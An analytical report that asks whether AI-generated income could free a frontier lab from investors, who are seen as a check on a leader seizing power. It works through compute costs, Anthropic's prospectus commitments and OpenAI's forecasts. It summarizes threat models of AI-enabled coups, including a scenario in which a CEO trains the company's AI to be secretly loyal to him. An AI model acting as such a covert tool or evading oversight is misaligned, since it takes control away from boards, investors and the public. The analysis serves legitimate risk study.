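# Whether AI-generated income could replace outside investment in frontier compute

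## The question and the accounting terms it needs

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. The largest labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, and much of that money comes from shareholders, lenders and suppliers who expect a return later.

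Because of this dependence, some people think the head of a lab could not seize power alone. Anyone who tried to do so using AI would need models at least as good as everyone else's. Keeping them that good takes more compute each year, and labs need investors' money to buy it. Investors can refuse, and presumably would if they saw a bid for power that put their stake at risk. The leader would then be unable to buy the compute the attempt required.

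The reply is short. AI that is capable enough to help someone seize power may also be capable enough to earn the money.

### Who has made the argument, and who has made the reply

The investor argument is more often assumed than worked out, and its parts are scattered across different sources. The easiest part to establish is the need for money. Competing at the frontier demands huge amounts of compute and a tolerance for long losses, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), an article on star researchers leaving to found their own companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and changed its structure in 2019, when it believed it needed more capital than donations could supply, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Five years later, Axios' *OpenAI's corporate soul at risk* (2024) remarked that $6.5 billion is a lot easier to raise as venture capital than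 as charity.

The need for money has already reshaped one lab, but it is much less clear whether investors would use their power to restrain a leader. In the best-known episode, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and much of the push to bring him back came from Microsoft, as Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) reported. Microsoft had no guaranteed seat on the board but had more leverage than any other backer. A *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will drift toward maximizing profit, despite the companies' attempts to limit what shareholders can demand. Investors who want profit will stop a leader who threatens it, but they may not stop one who seems likely to deliver it.

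Two detailed accounts of how a company chief might take power give investors almost no part. One of them, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers money mostly in passing. The paper notes that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labor, and that a similar share of output might go to AI once AI outperforms people at most tasks. It expects revenue to start far lower, because businesses take time to adopt new tools, but says labs could attract massive investment in the meantime. In one illustrative scenario, a company raises trillions of dollars "in revenues and investments" and builds factories and robots with it, and the government is the outsider that finally tries to intervene. The paper also treats rising development costs as a danger in themselves, since fewer projects can afford to compete.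 The closest it comes to supporting the investor argument is a rule in its appendix that AI systems should not help executives undermine oversight by boards or shareholders.

On this account, AI developers would still need outside money after AI becomes very capable, to cover the period before it brings in sales. A refusal to invest would matter most during that period.

Alex Kastner's AI Futures Project scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, has no investors in it. The fictional chief executive begins to consider a takeover in July 2027 and orders the decisive step, training the company's AI to be secretly loyal, in August. Outsiders don't know about this, so they can't refuse anything. The company gets more compute in early 2028, when the US president uses emergency production powers to hand over rival projects' computing capacity. Kastner describes the commercial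 alternative in a footnote. Better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys a larger share of the world's new chips at higher prices, and the chips make better AI. This loop is the most compact form of the reply to the investor argument, though Kastner does not present it as a reply and gives no figures for it.

Most of the people who have spelled out how a lab could support itself with income from its own AI were writing about business. *A Business Model for AI* (Bayesian Investor, 2025), a blog post, predicts that competition will push the price of chatbots down toward the cost of the compute behind them. It expects labs to withhold their strongest models and use them to staff startups that the labs create. Abramovitch (2026), a former trader, reaches a similar forecast from the investors' side in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*. Abramovitch thinks labs that lose money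 have about one more round of funding left, perhaps $250–500 billion for a company valued at $1.5–2.5 trillion, but probably not $1 trillion for one valued above $4 trillion. After that, keeping models in-house and earning money with them looks attractive. A commenter objected that labs could sell shares to the public and continue as before. Abramovitch answered that the supply of capital for such risky investments is finite, and that larger pools of money are invested more cautiously.

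If Abramovitch is right, a lab has an ordinary commercial reason to stop relying on investors, and a leader with worse intentions could cite the same reason.

A related worry is that AI agents beyond human control could earn money and buy their own computing power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described such agents as "self-sovereign", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The arithmetic of earning and spending would be much the same for them, but this report is about a company whose leaders remain in charge of it.

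### A small invented lab

Whether a lab "needs" investors depends on which line of its accounts one reads. Take an invented lab called Larch. In a steady year it takes in $12 billion from customers, pays $7 billion to rent compute and spends $2 billion on staff and everything else. The remaining $3 billion is its operating cash flow: the cash a business takes in from its activities minus the cash it spends running them. Larch also buys $1 billion of chips. Money spent on buying long-lived equipment and buildings, as opposed to renting them, is capital expenditure. Subtract it from operating cash flow and the result is free cash flow, here $2 billion. (Taxes and interest stay out of the example.)

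Profit is calculated differently, because accountants spread the price of equipment over its useful life. Larch has bought $1 billion of chips every year for some time, and each batch lasts five years. It therefore records an annual expense of $200 million for each of the five batches in use, $1 billion in all, and reports a profit of $2 billion. If Larch did not grow, it would need no outside investment.

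Now suppose its rivals double their spending on compute and Larch wants to keep up by raising its own from $8 billion to $16 billion. The extra compute goes into training a model that Larch can't sell until the following year, so its income doesn't change this year.

| $ billions | Steady year | Doubling by renting | Doubling by buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rented compute | 7 | 15 | 7 |
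| Staff and other costs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operating cash flow | 3 | −5 | 3 |
| Capital expenditure | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Free cash flow | 2 | −6 | −6 |
| Profit | 2 | −6 | 0.4 |

Larch has $2 billion left over from the steady year, so it is $4 billion short whichever way it doubles. If it buys the chips, it can report a small profit in the same year that it cannot pay its bills alone. The missing $4 billion has to come from outside investment, a term that covers new shareholders, lenders, and suppliers who wait for payment or contribute equipment. A chipmaker that lets Larch pay two years later covers the shortfall as well as a shareholder would, but it can refuse just as easily.

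The fastest growth in compute that a lab can pay for without outside investment is its self-funded growth. Larch could use up its savings and spend $12 billion on rented and purchased compute, half as much again as before, but only once. After that the limit is

growth = *r* × (1 − *k*) − 1,

where *r* is the revenue that a dollar of compute brings in the following year and *k* is the share of revenue that goes to other costs. Larch earns $1.50 per dollar and spends a sixth of its revenue on other things, so its compute can grow by 25% a year. To double every year, it would need to earn $2.40 per dollar.

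The delay between paying for compute and earning from it is the main cause of Larch's loss. If each dollar spent on extra compute earned $1.50 immediately, Larch's revenue would double to $24 billion, enough to cover $16 billion of compute and $4 billion of other costs with $4 billion left over. A commenter on Abramovitch's essay says real labs lose money because they size their research compute for next year's sales, so they would become profitable as soon as they stopped growing. They could also move chips from research to serving customers within weeks or months, if enough customers were waiting.

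A compute commitment is a signed promise to pay for future compute, often whether or not the lab uses it, which makes it harder for a lab to stop expanding. If Larch had already promised to rent $15 billion of compute next year, it would still owe that amount if it decided not to expand. The same commenter guesses that a lab needs about two years' notice to cancel construction cheaply and one year to delay it at a tolerable cost, and only if its contracts are flexible.

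Compute return is the revenue earned per dollar spent on compute in the same period. Larch's is $1.50 in the steady year and $0.75 in the year of doubling, although its products are no worse, so a low figure can mean either weak sales or fast growth. With other costs at a sixth of revenue, Larch covers all its bills whenever its compute return is at least $1.20. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Labs tend to publicize this figure, but they have to pay their bills in cash. If Larch's monthly sales had climbed through the year and reached $1.5 billion in December, it could announce a run rate of $18 billion after taking in only $12 billion.

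Some labs belong to a hyperscaler, a cloud or internet company that builds data centers on a massive scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. Google DeepMind, for instance, can draw on what Alphabet earns from advertising. Its leaders still have to ask for money, but they ask their parent company.

### Customers are outsiders too

Customer income is what a lab earns by selling access to its models, and it makes up all of Larch's revenue. A lab can also earn own-account income by using its models itself, for paid work, trading or businesses of its own. Both kinds reduce the need for investors, but they leave a lab's leaders with very different amounts of freedom.

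A lab funded by customers instead of investors still depends on outsiders. Customers can leave, and may do so because of a scandal or a better rival, but they have less influence over the lab than investors do. An investor who puts in billions can ask for accounts, plans and sometimes a board seat before handing over the money. A subscriber looks at the product and the price, and a million subscribers would have to act together to have the same effect as one large investor refusing to fund the lab. A few very large customers, such as governments or cloud companies that resell the models, would have influence closer to an investor's.

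Own-account income also involves outsiders. Someone has to hire the AI, take the other side of the trade or buy what the lab's businesses make. But these people don't need access to the lab's best models, and they may not know whose AI they are dealing with.

The two kinds of income also compete. A chip that runs a lab's own trading system cannot serve a subscriber at the same time. A lab that kept its newest models to itself would probably wreck its sales of access to software developers, as Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* points out. Adding a lab's possible own-account income to its present sales would therefore overstate what it could earn.

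Neither kind of income would make a lab fully independent of outsiders. A lab with plenty of cash still needs someone to sell it chips and connect it to the power grid. Governments could also pay for training. In *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) sort possible futures by who pays for it, governments or the private sector. Public money would make a lab dependent on officials instead of shareholders.

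### Four tests

The question of whether AI income could replace outside investment can be split into several tests, listed below from easiest to hardest. A lab might pass the easy ones long before the hard ones.

1. Covering present costs. The lab's income pays for the compute it uses now and for everything else it spends. Larch passes in its steady year. A lab that passes can survive a refusal from investors, but it may fall behind rivals who are still raising money.

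2. Covering growth at the frontier's pace. Income also pays for compute that grows as fast as that of the leading competitors, so free cash flow stays at or above zero while the lab keeps up. Larch fails if the pace is a doubling every year. Investors lose their veto over a lab that passes, though its customers keep theirs.

3. Doing so without customers. Own-account income alone pays the whole bill, growth included. This is the independence that the reply to the investor argument assumes when it has a leader acting against the wishes of everyone outside the company. It is a demanding standard, though a much lower one than a company outgrowing the rest of the world economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats that prospect as unlikely but plausible, and even there better demonstrations may help the company by attracting more investment.

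4. Doing so unnoticed. The lab earns and spends all this money without investors, trading partners, suppliers or the authorities working out what is going on. A lab that passed only the third test would be independent in plain view, and a government that saw it coming could still act.

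## Working out what frontier compute costs a year

Each of the four tests compares a lab's income with its compute bill, so the first step is to work out that bill. Published figures for Anthropic alone range from $482 million to $900.9 billion. Both of those figures are correct, but neither is the amount of cash the company has to pay for compute in a year.

There are two ways to estimate what a lab's compute costs a year. One is to work out how many gigawatts of data center the lab uses and multiply by the price of a gigawatt. This works even for a lab that publishes nothing, but the price is a rough estimate. The other is to add up the payments the lab has promised in its contracts. This is more exact, but it requires a payment schedule, which Anthropic has published and OpenAI has not.

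### The price of a gigawatt

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, because AI chips change every year or two while a site's power supply stays much the same. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, needs roughly 2 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, so a gigawatt can run about 500,000 of them.

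Builders don't publish a standard price per gigawatt, but the borrowing behind Anthropic's expansion allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, identified nearly $50 billion of debt for five data centers and for leases on more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. This suggests a price of about $50 billion per gigawatt. The actual figure is higher if some of the money came from sources other than debt, and lower if the chips draw well over a gigawatt.

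A second method gives a similar answer. A company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic owes about $35 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data center's cost. If the $35 billion paid for about one gigawatt of chips, which seems likely, the whole data center would cost about $44 billion. A reasonable working figure is $50 billion, give or take $10 billion.

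A lab that rents pays this back in installments. Suppose the owner of a $50 billion, one-gigawatt data center wants to earn 9% a year on the money. Recovering the $40 billion spent on chips and gear within five years takes $10.3 billion a year. Five years is the length of Anthropic's equipment leases from the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Recovering the other $10 billion, spent on buildings and power equipment, over perhaps twenty years takes $1.1 billion a year. Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour adds $0.6 billion a year.

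The total is $12 billion a year, before maintenance, staff and any extra profit for the owner. An online forum estimate of $12–15 billion a year per gigawatt therefore looks about right for a long contract. The total depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful. Google expects its servers to last about six years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of big technology companies' spending. On that assumption, the rent drops to $10.6 billion a year.

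### Rental prices in late 2026

A lab can also rent chips by the hour, at prices that change from week to week. Most of these prices rose in November, although some reports had them falling late in the year. The B200 rose 4.7% in the week to November 28, to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200, also rose, while the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) also reports that rental prices rose over the month. The average price of using AI models, which is easy to confuse with the price of the chips, fell that month.

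At $9.52 an hour, a gigawatt of B200s would cost $42 billion for a full year, about three times the rent on a long contract and nearly the price of building the whole facility. Even H100s, which Nvidia announced in 2022, would cost more than the forum estimate. In mid-October they rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of them would cost $17 billion a year at the transaction price and $22 billion at the advertised price.

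Hourly prices may be a poor guide to what a lab would pay for a whole gigawatt, because it might get a discount or its order might drive the price up. But Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion as hourly prices. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year terms (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its total compute cost in the previous quarter was $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

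To get compute at a low price, a lab has to sign a long contract, which means convincing the provider that it will still be paying years from now. A leader who wanted to expand fast without doing that would have to pay the higher prices charged for short-term contracts.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A US company must publish a prospectus describing its finances and obligations before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 10. The amended version lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

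The $70.7 billion is the closest thing to an annual bill in these documents. It is about three times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the second quarter, and would rent about five gigawatts at $12–15 billion per gigawatt. After those 12 months, $380.9 billion remains for the three and a quarter years to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. The average then falls to $30 billion a year, but only because Anthropic hasn't yet signed for most of the compute it will want in the 2030s.

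These are also minimums. Anthropic can rent more whenever it finds capacity, as it did in the third quarter, and some of its costs can rise even if it rents nothing more. Global Data Center Hub points out that certain power arrangements run for 20 years and pass on the cost of fuel without a cap.

Earlier reports gave much lower totals. In September, when reporters had seen only a draft of the prospectus, Reuters counted at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The largest items were $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon.

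The version that Anthropic published in October left the overall total blank, so readers calculated it themselves. Forlini added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031 and got $542–567 billion, although Anthropic excludes the capacity estimate from its own table of commitments. Tully counted seven infrastructure contracts and got $630 billion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at "roughly $800b". A similar total, about $832 billion, comes from adding $265.6 billion of minimum purchases, $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by June 30, and about $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic took on afterwards. But Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the prospectus overlap, so adding them can count the same contract twice. On November 2, Anthropic filled in the figure it had left blank, $895.4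 billion, and raised it eight days later.

Some of the increase is new business. Between the September draft and the November amendments, the amount promised to Google grew to $121.3 billion, and the amount promised to Microsoft grew from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Deals with Elon Musk's companies went from a maximum of $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. These changes add up to only about $60 billion, so most of the gap between $518 billion and $900.9 billion must come from other contracts and from wider definitions.

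Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion, by Dina's account, or 70% of Tully's $630 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange its compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. He has also said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile to be sure of meeting its obligations.

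The contracts also change when outsiders can refuse to supply compute. A supplier that has signed through 2030 has presumably committed to deliver as long as the customer pays. A leader who turned against the shareholders in 2028 would already have the right to much of that year's compute and would need only the cash to pay for it. It is unclear how firmly the suppliers are bound, however. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could put their own compute needs first.

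### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI has not gone public, so its figures come from presentations to investors and partners. In July 2026 it projected spending about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That averages $171 billion a year, enough to rent 11 to 14 gigawatts of compute.

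In February OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the company described the February figure as compute alone. Parekh (2026), in a September newsletter in *AI*, gives a third figure of $750 billion and compares it with $517 billion for Anthropic.

OpenAI's $856 billion and Anthropic's $451.6 billion are not directly comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI has promised nearly twice as much. Anthropic's figure counts signed minimums from October 2026 onward, while OpenAI's is a plan for five full years, which is easier to cut than a contract. The plan may also be out of date already, because OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

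Partners finance a large part of OpenAI's building work. Stan cites this to explain why the company's projected cash burn to 2030 fell between May and July, even though its compute plan was far above February's target. Some of those partners are also shareholders. In February, OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, and described new compute arrangements with both (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). These two suppliers therefore provided nearly three-quarters of the money. If they lost confidence in OpenAI, it could lose investors and suppliers at the same time.

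### Why capital expenditure misleads

Capital expenditure understates what Anthropic spends on compute. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment, well below the cost of a single large data center, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion. By June 30 it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025. These leases start between 2026 and 2028, and until they do, they appear in the notes to the accounts and cost almost nothing.

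Landlords, developers, cloud companies and chip lessors pay for the chips and data centers up front, largely with borrowed money, and their lenders lend because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the $35 billion that the chip-leasing company owes, according to Cape Fear Advisors. TeraWulf, a data center developer, has a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028. If Anthropic stopped paying, the first losses would fall on people who may never have bought shares in an AI lab.

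Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic more directly. Broadcom has agreed to notes of up to $42 billion to cover chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so if Anthropic used the whole amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Forlini lists a further $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives at least one supplier a formal way to withhold money.

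Renting therefore complicates the investor argument. A lab that pays its rent from its own income needs no new outside money, but its landlords need about $50 billion for each new gigawatt before they receive the first payment. If lenders refused to back the next landlord, the lab would have to pay for construction itself, at $50 billion up front instead of $12–15 billion a year. Lenders therefore still have a veto, but their main concern is whether the rent will be paid, and they have little reason to ask what the tenant's leaders intend.

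Anthropic is moving partway toward owning its compute. Under its Anthropic Direct program, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities run by partners. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic also expects to buy more equipment outright. Its capital expenditure will then rise, perhaps steeply, and part of the increase will be spending that used to appear as rent.

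An accounting choice alone can change the figure by billions of dollars. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of a building's useful life as a purchase, which counts as capital expenditure, and a shorter one as ordinary rent, which doesn't. In July Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, so more of its leases became ordinary rent. The July edition of the same tally, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), explains that this lowered Microsoft's planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what the company meant to spend. Meta had $279 billion of future data center leases outside its capital expenditure in the summer, according to eMarketer's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* (2026).

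### The hyperscalers' plans, and counting twice

Hyperscalers pay for much of the construction that labs do not fund themselves. As of October 2026, the four largest planned to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure that year, by Fitzgerald's count: about $220 billion by Amazon, $195–205 billion by Google, $170 billion by Microsoft and $135–145 billion by Meta. The total was $735–750 billion in the July edition, and most of the decline since then reflects Microsoft's leases. Actual spending still rose 84% from a year earlier in the third quarter, to more than $210 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

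Adding the labs' commitments to this figure would count some spending twice, because cloud companies build data centers to deliver the capacity they have sold to the labs, and the labs' rent pays them back. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

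Suppose Amazon builds a gigawatt for $50 billion and rents it to Larch, the invented lab, for $13 billion a year over five years. Adding Amazon's construction cost to Larch's $65 billion in rent gives $115 billion, for a facility that cost $50 billion to build. Future purchase commitments may add a third layer. Google had $924 billion of them at the end of September, and some of that probably pays for chips that Anthropic will rent.

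The hyperscalers' total also includes spending that has little to do with frontier labs. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, $51.1 billion of it on its cloud business and the rest on its other operations. The total is useful mainly as a measure of how much construction the world's largest companies can finance in a year. A lab's own annual compute cost is the rent it pays plus the equipment it buys that year.

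### The sums a self-funding lab would have to find

The table below applies the prices above to a lab at about Anthropic's contracted scale and at two larger sizes. A lab that doubled its compute every year would go from the first row to the last in two years. OpenAI's planned average of $171 billion a year falls between the second and third rows.

The rent column shows what a lab would pay if landlords can still borrow. If they can't, a lab that wants to double in size would have to pay the amount in the construction column on top of the cost of running what it already has. Both columns cover only compute, not salaries, taxes or interest on old debts. They also assume the price of a gigawatt stays the same, which may be optimistic, since Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion because of the higher cost of memory. Better chips do more computing per gigawatt, but they won't lower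 the bill for a lab whose rivals have the same chips.

| Scale of the lab | Yearly rent on long contracts ($ billions) | Building as much again ($ billions, paid up front) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts (about present scale) | 60–75 | 250 | Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 |
| 10 gigawatts | 120–150 | 500 | Anthropic's signed minimums average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 |
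| 20 gigawatts | 240–300 | 1,000 | The four largest hyperscalers together plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 |

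## Checking whether sales of AI already cover the cost

A lab at Anthropic's present scale pays $60–75 billion a year in rent on long contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $67.8 billion a year and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Anthropic's sales nearly cover its costs, and on some measures they already do. OpenAI expects its spending to far exceed its revenue this year and next.

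### Two labs in the same quarter

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Its operating cash flow was $3.93 billion, and its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion after it spent $482 million on equipment, by Tully's calculation. In the third quarter, revenue rose another 47%, to $17.0 billion. Operating cash flow for the first nine months reached $6.6 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, so about $2.7 billion of it came in the third quarter. In the same nine months of 2025, Anthropic's operations used $2 billion in cash.

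Part of that cash may be interest on money raised from investors. American accounting rules count interest received as operating cash flow. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at midyear and $132 billion at the end of September. If it earned 4% a year on that money, interest brought in about $1.3 billion in the third quarter, nearly half of the total.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, Rijo reports. Compute and infrastructure expense rose 78% from the second quarter, to $9.9 billion, and about half of that was the expensive short-term compute. Anthropic recorded another $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges and share-based pay, it still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15% (Nolan,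 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

| $ billions | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | 2.2 | 2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
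| The same as a share of revenue | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's sales grew slightly faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter, but its losses grew too. Dina (2026) summarizes the figures, which come from documents and investor briefings that newspapers obtained, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, excluding pay in shares. Including that pay, its operating loss for the quarter was about $13.5 billion.

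OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion for 2026, Dina reports, which implies spending of about $80 billion. For 2027 it forecasts revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion, which implies spending of about $145 billion. The smaller burn depends on revenue tripling in a year, which would take growth of about 32% a quarter from the end of 2026. If revenue only doubled and spending stayed as forecast, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027. Even the plan it showed investors in July projected negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion between 2026 and 2030.

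Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic reports the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI reports only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, but it doesn't change how much either lab has left to spend on compute, because the cloud company keeps its cut in both cases.

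### An $80 billion loss that used no cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Taken alone, that loss would suggest that the company could not last a month without investors.

Most of the loss, about $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes and similar arrangements. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose Larch, the invented lab, borrows $1 billion and gives the lender the right to take 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time, instead of repayment. If the price rises to $300, the lender can claim shares worth $3 billion, so Larch has to record a debt of $3 billion and a loss of $2 billion, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

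This happened to Anthropic as its value rose. Mowshowitz adds that the notes were, in effect, already converted into shares. The same kind of charge made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. The charge is a real cost to the earlier shareholders, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's ability to pay its rent. The operating loss for the first half was only $0.7 billion, and even that included non-cash charges.

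### Next year's bill and this year's sales

Anthropic has $70.7 billion in compute payments due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than the $67.8 billion it would take in if every quarter were like the third. But revenue also has to cover staff, sales and other costs, which took about 27 cents of each dollar in the third quarter (again leaving out donation charges and pay in shares). At that rate, sales of $67.8 billion would leave about $50 billion for compute, $21 billion less than the payments due.

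But Anthropic's sales are still growing, and rose by 47% in the third quarter. To pay the $70.7 billion and its other costs, it needs revenue of about $97 billion over the 12 months, which it would reach if sales grew by 15% a quarter. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, 18% above the third-quarter average, which would put Anthropic roughly on course. If it also rented $20 billion of compute that it had not yet signed for, it would need sales to grow by 26% a quarter. That is still well below the recent pace, though Anthropic expects growth to slow.

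So Anthropic's income probably covers its present costs, which is the first test. It might even cover next year's larger bill, but Anthropic can't be sure of this when it signs the contracts.

Anthropic has to commit to buying compute years ahead, but its customers make no matching commitment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic owes for the next 12 months alone. The five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue, so losing one or two of them would be noticeable.

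Ordering too little compute also raises costs. Anthropic bought short-term compute in the third quarter because demand exceeded its long-term capacity. If the $5.0 billion it spent on this bought only half as much compute as a long-term contract would have, the shortage added $2.5 billion to its costs that quarter. Without that extra cost, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion instead of a loss. The weak quarter may therefore reflect a shortage of long-term capacity rather than a lack of customers.

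Some of the compute bill could be cut, since much of it pays for research. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, about a quarter of all compute and infrastructure expense. A lab that stopped training new models could live comfortably on its sales for a while. But that would be little use to a leader who needed the best models in the world, and customers would probably leave once a rival's models were better.

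### Why Anthropic raised more than $100 billion anyway

In November 2026, a company with positive free cash flow and more than $120 billion in hand held one of the largest share sales in history. It raised $91.6 billion before fees in the public offering, according to Anthropic (2026). It also sold $26.0 billion of shares at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC, most of which supply it with chips or computing capacity.

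Giving early investors a chance to sell explains little about why Anthropic went public, because existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of shares in the offering. A shortage of cash doesn't explain it either. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised over its lifetime.

The commitments are a better explanation. Anthropic held $132 billion in September, and the two November sales added $117.6 billion, bringing the total to about $250 billion. Its signed commitments to the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion. If annual sales stayed at $67.8 billion, they would contribute about $210 billion to compute, after other costs, over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030. That would leave about $240 billion to cover, which is close to what Anthropic holds.

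Anthropic can therefore meet all its commitments up to 2031 without selling another share, even if its sales never rise again. If sales fell by half and other costs stayed the same, the money would run out in 2029. These rough sums leave out taxes, interest and any equipment Anthropic buys beyond what it has signed for, and they assume payments are spread evenly. But they suggest that the share sale serves mainly as insurance for the landlords and their lenders, who are putting up far more money than the shareholders did. The sale also prepares Anthropic to spend on equipment under Anthropic Direct, an approach Tully calls "highly capital-intensive".

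The share sale also changes when investors can refuse to fund Anthropic. They could have refused in November 2026, but they bought the shares. Shareholders can't take back money they have already paid in, and a leader who turned against them in 2028 would still be spending it. A threat to refuse further funding would matter only if the frontier moved faster than Anthropic's existing contracts allow, or if its sales fell sharply.

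OpenAI is in a weaker position. It announced $110 billion of funding in February and expects to burn $85 billion across 2026 and 2027. The funding might last through both years if all of it arrives and the forecasts hold, though this year's forecast did not.

### How fast a lab can grow on its own cash

The second test is harder because a lab also has to keep up with rivals. How much it can grow on its own income depends on whether it rents or buys compute.

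For a lab that rents, and whose cash this year has to pay for next year's compute, the formula is the one that gave Larch 25% a year:

growth = *r* × (1 − *k*) − 1.

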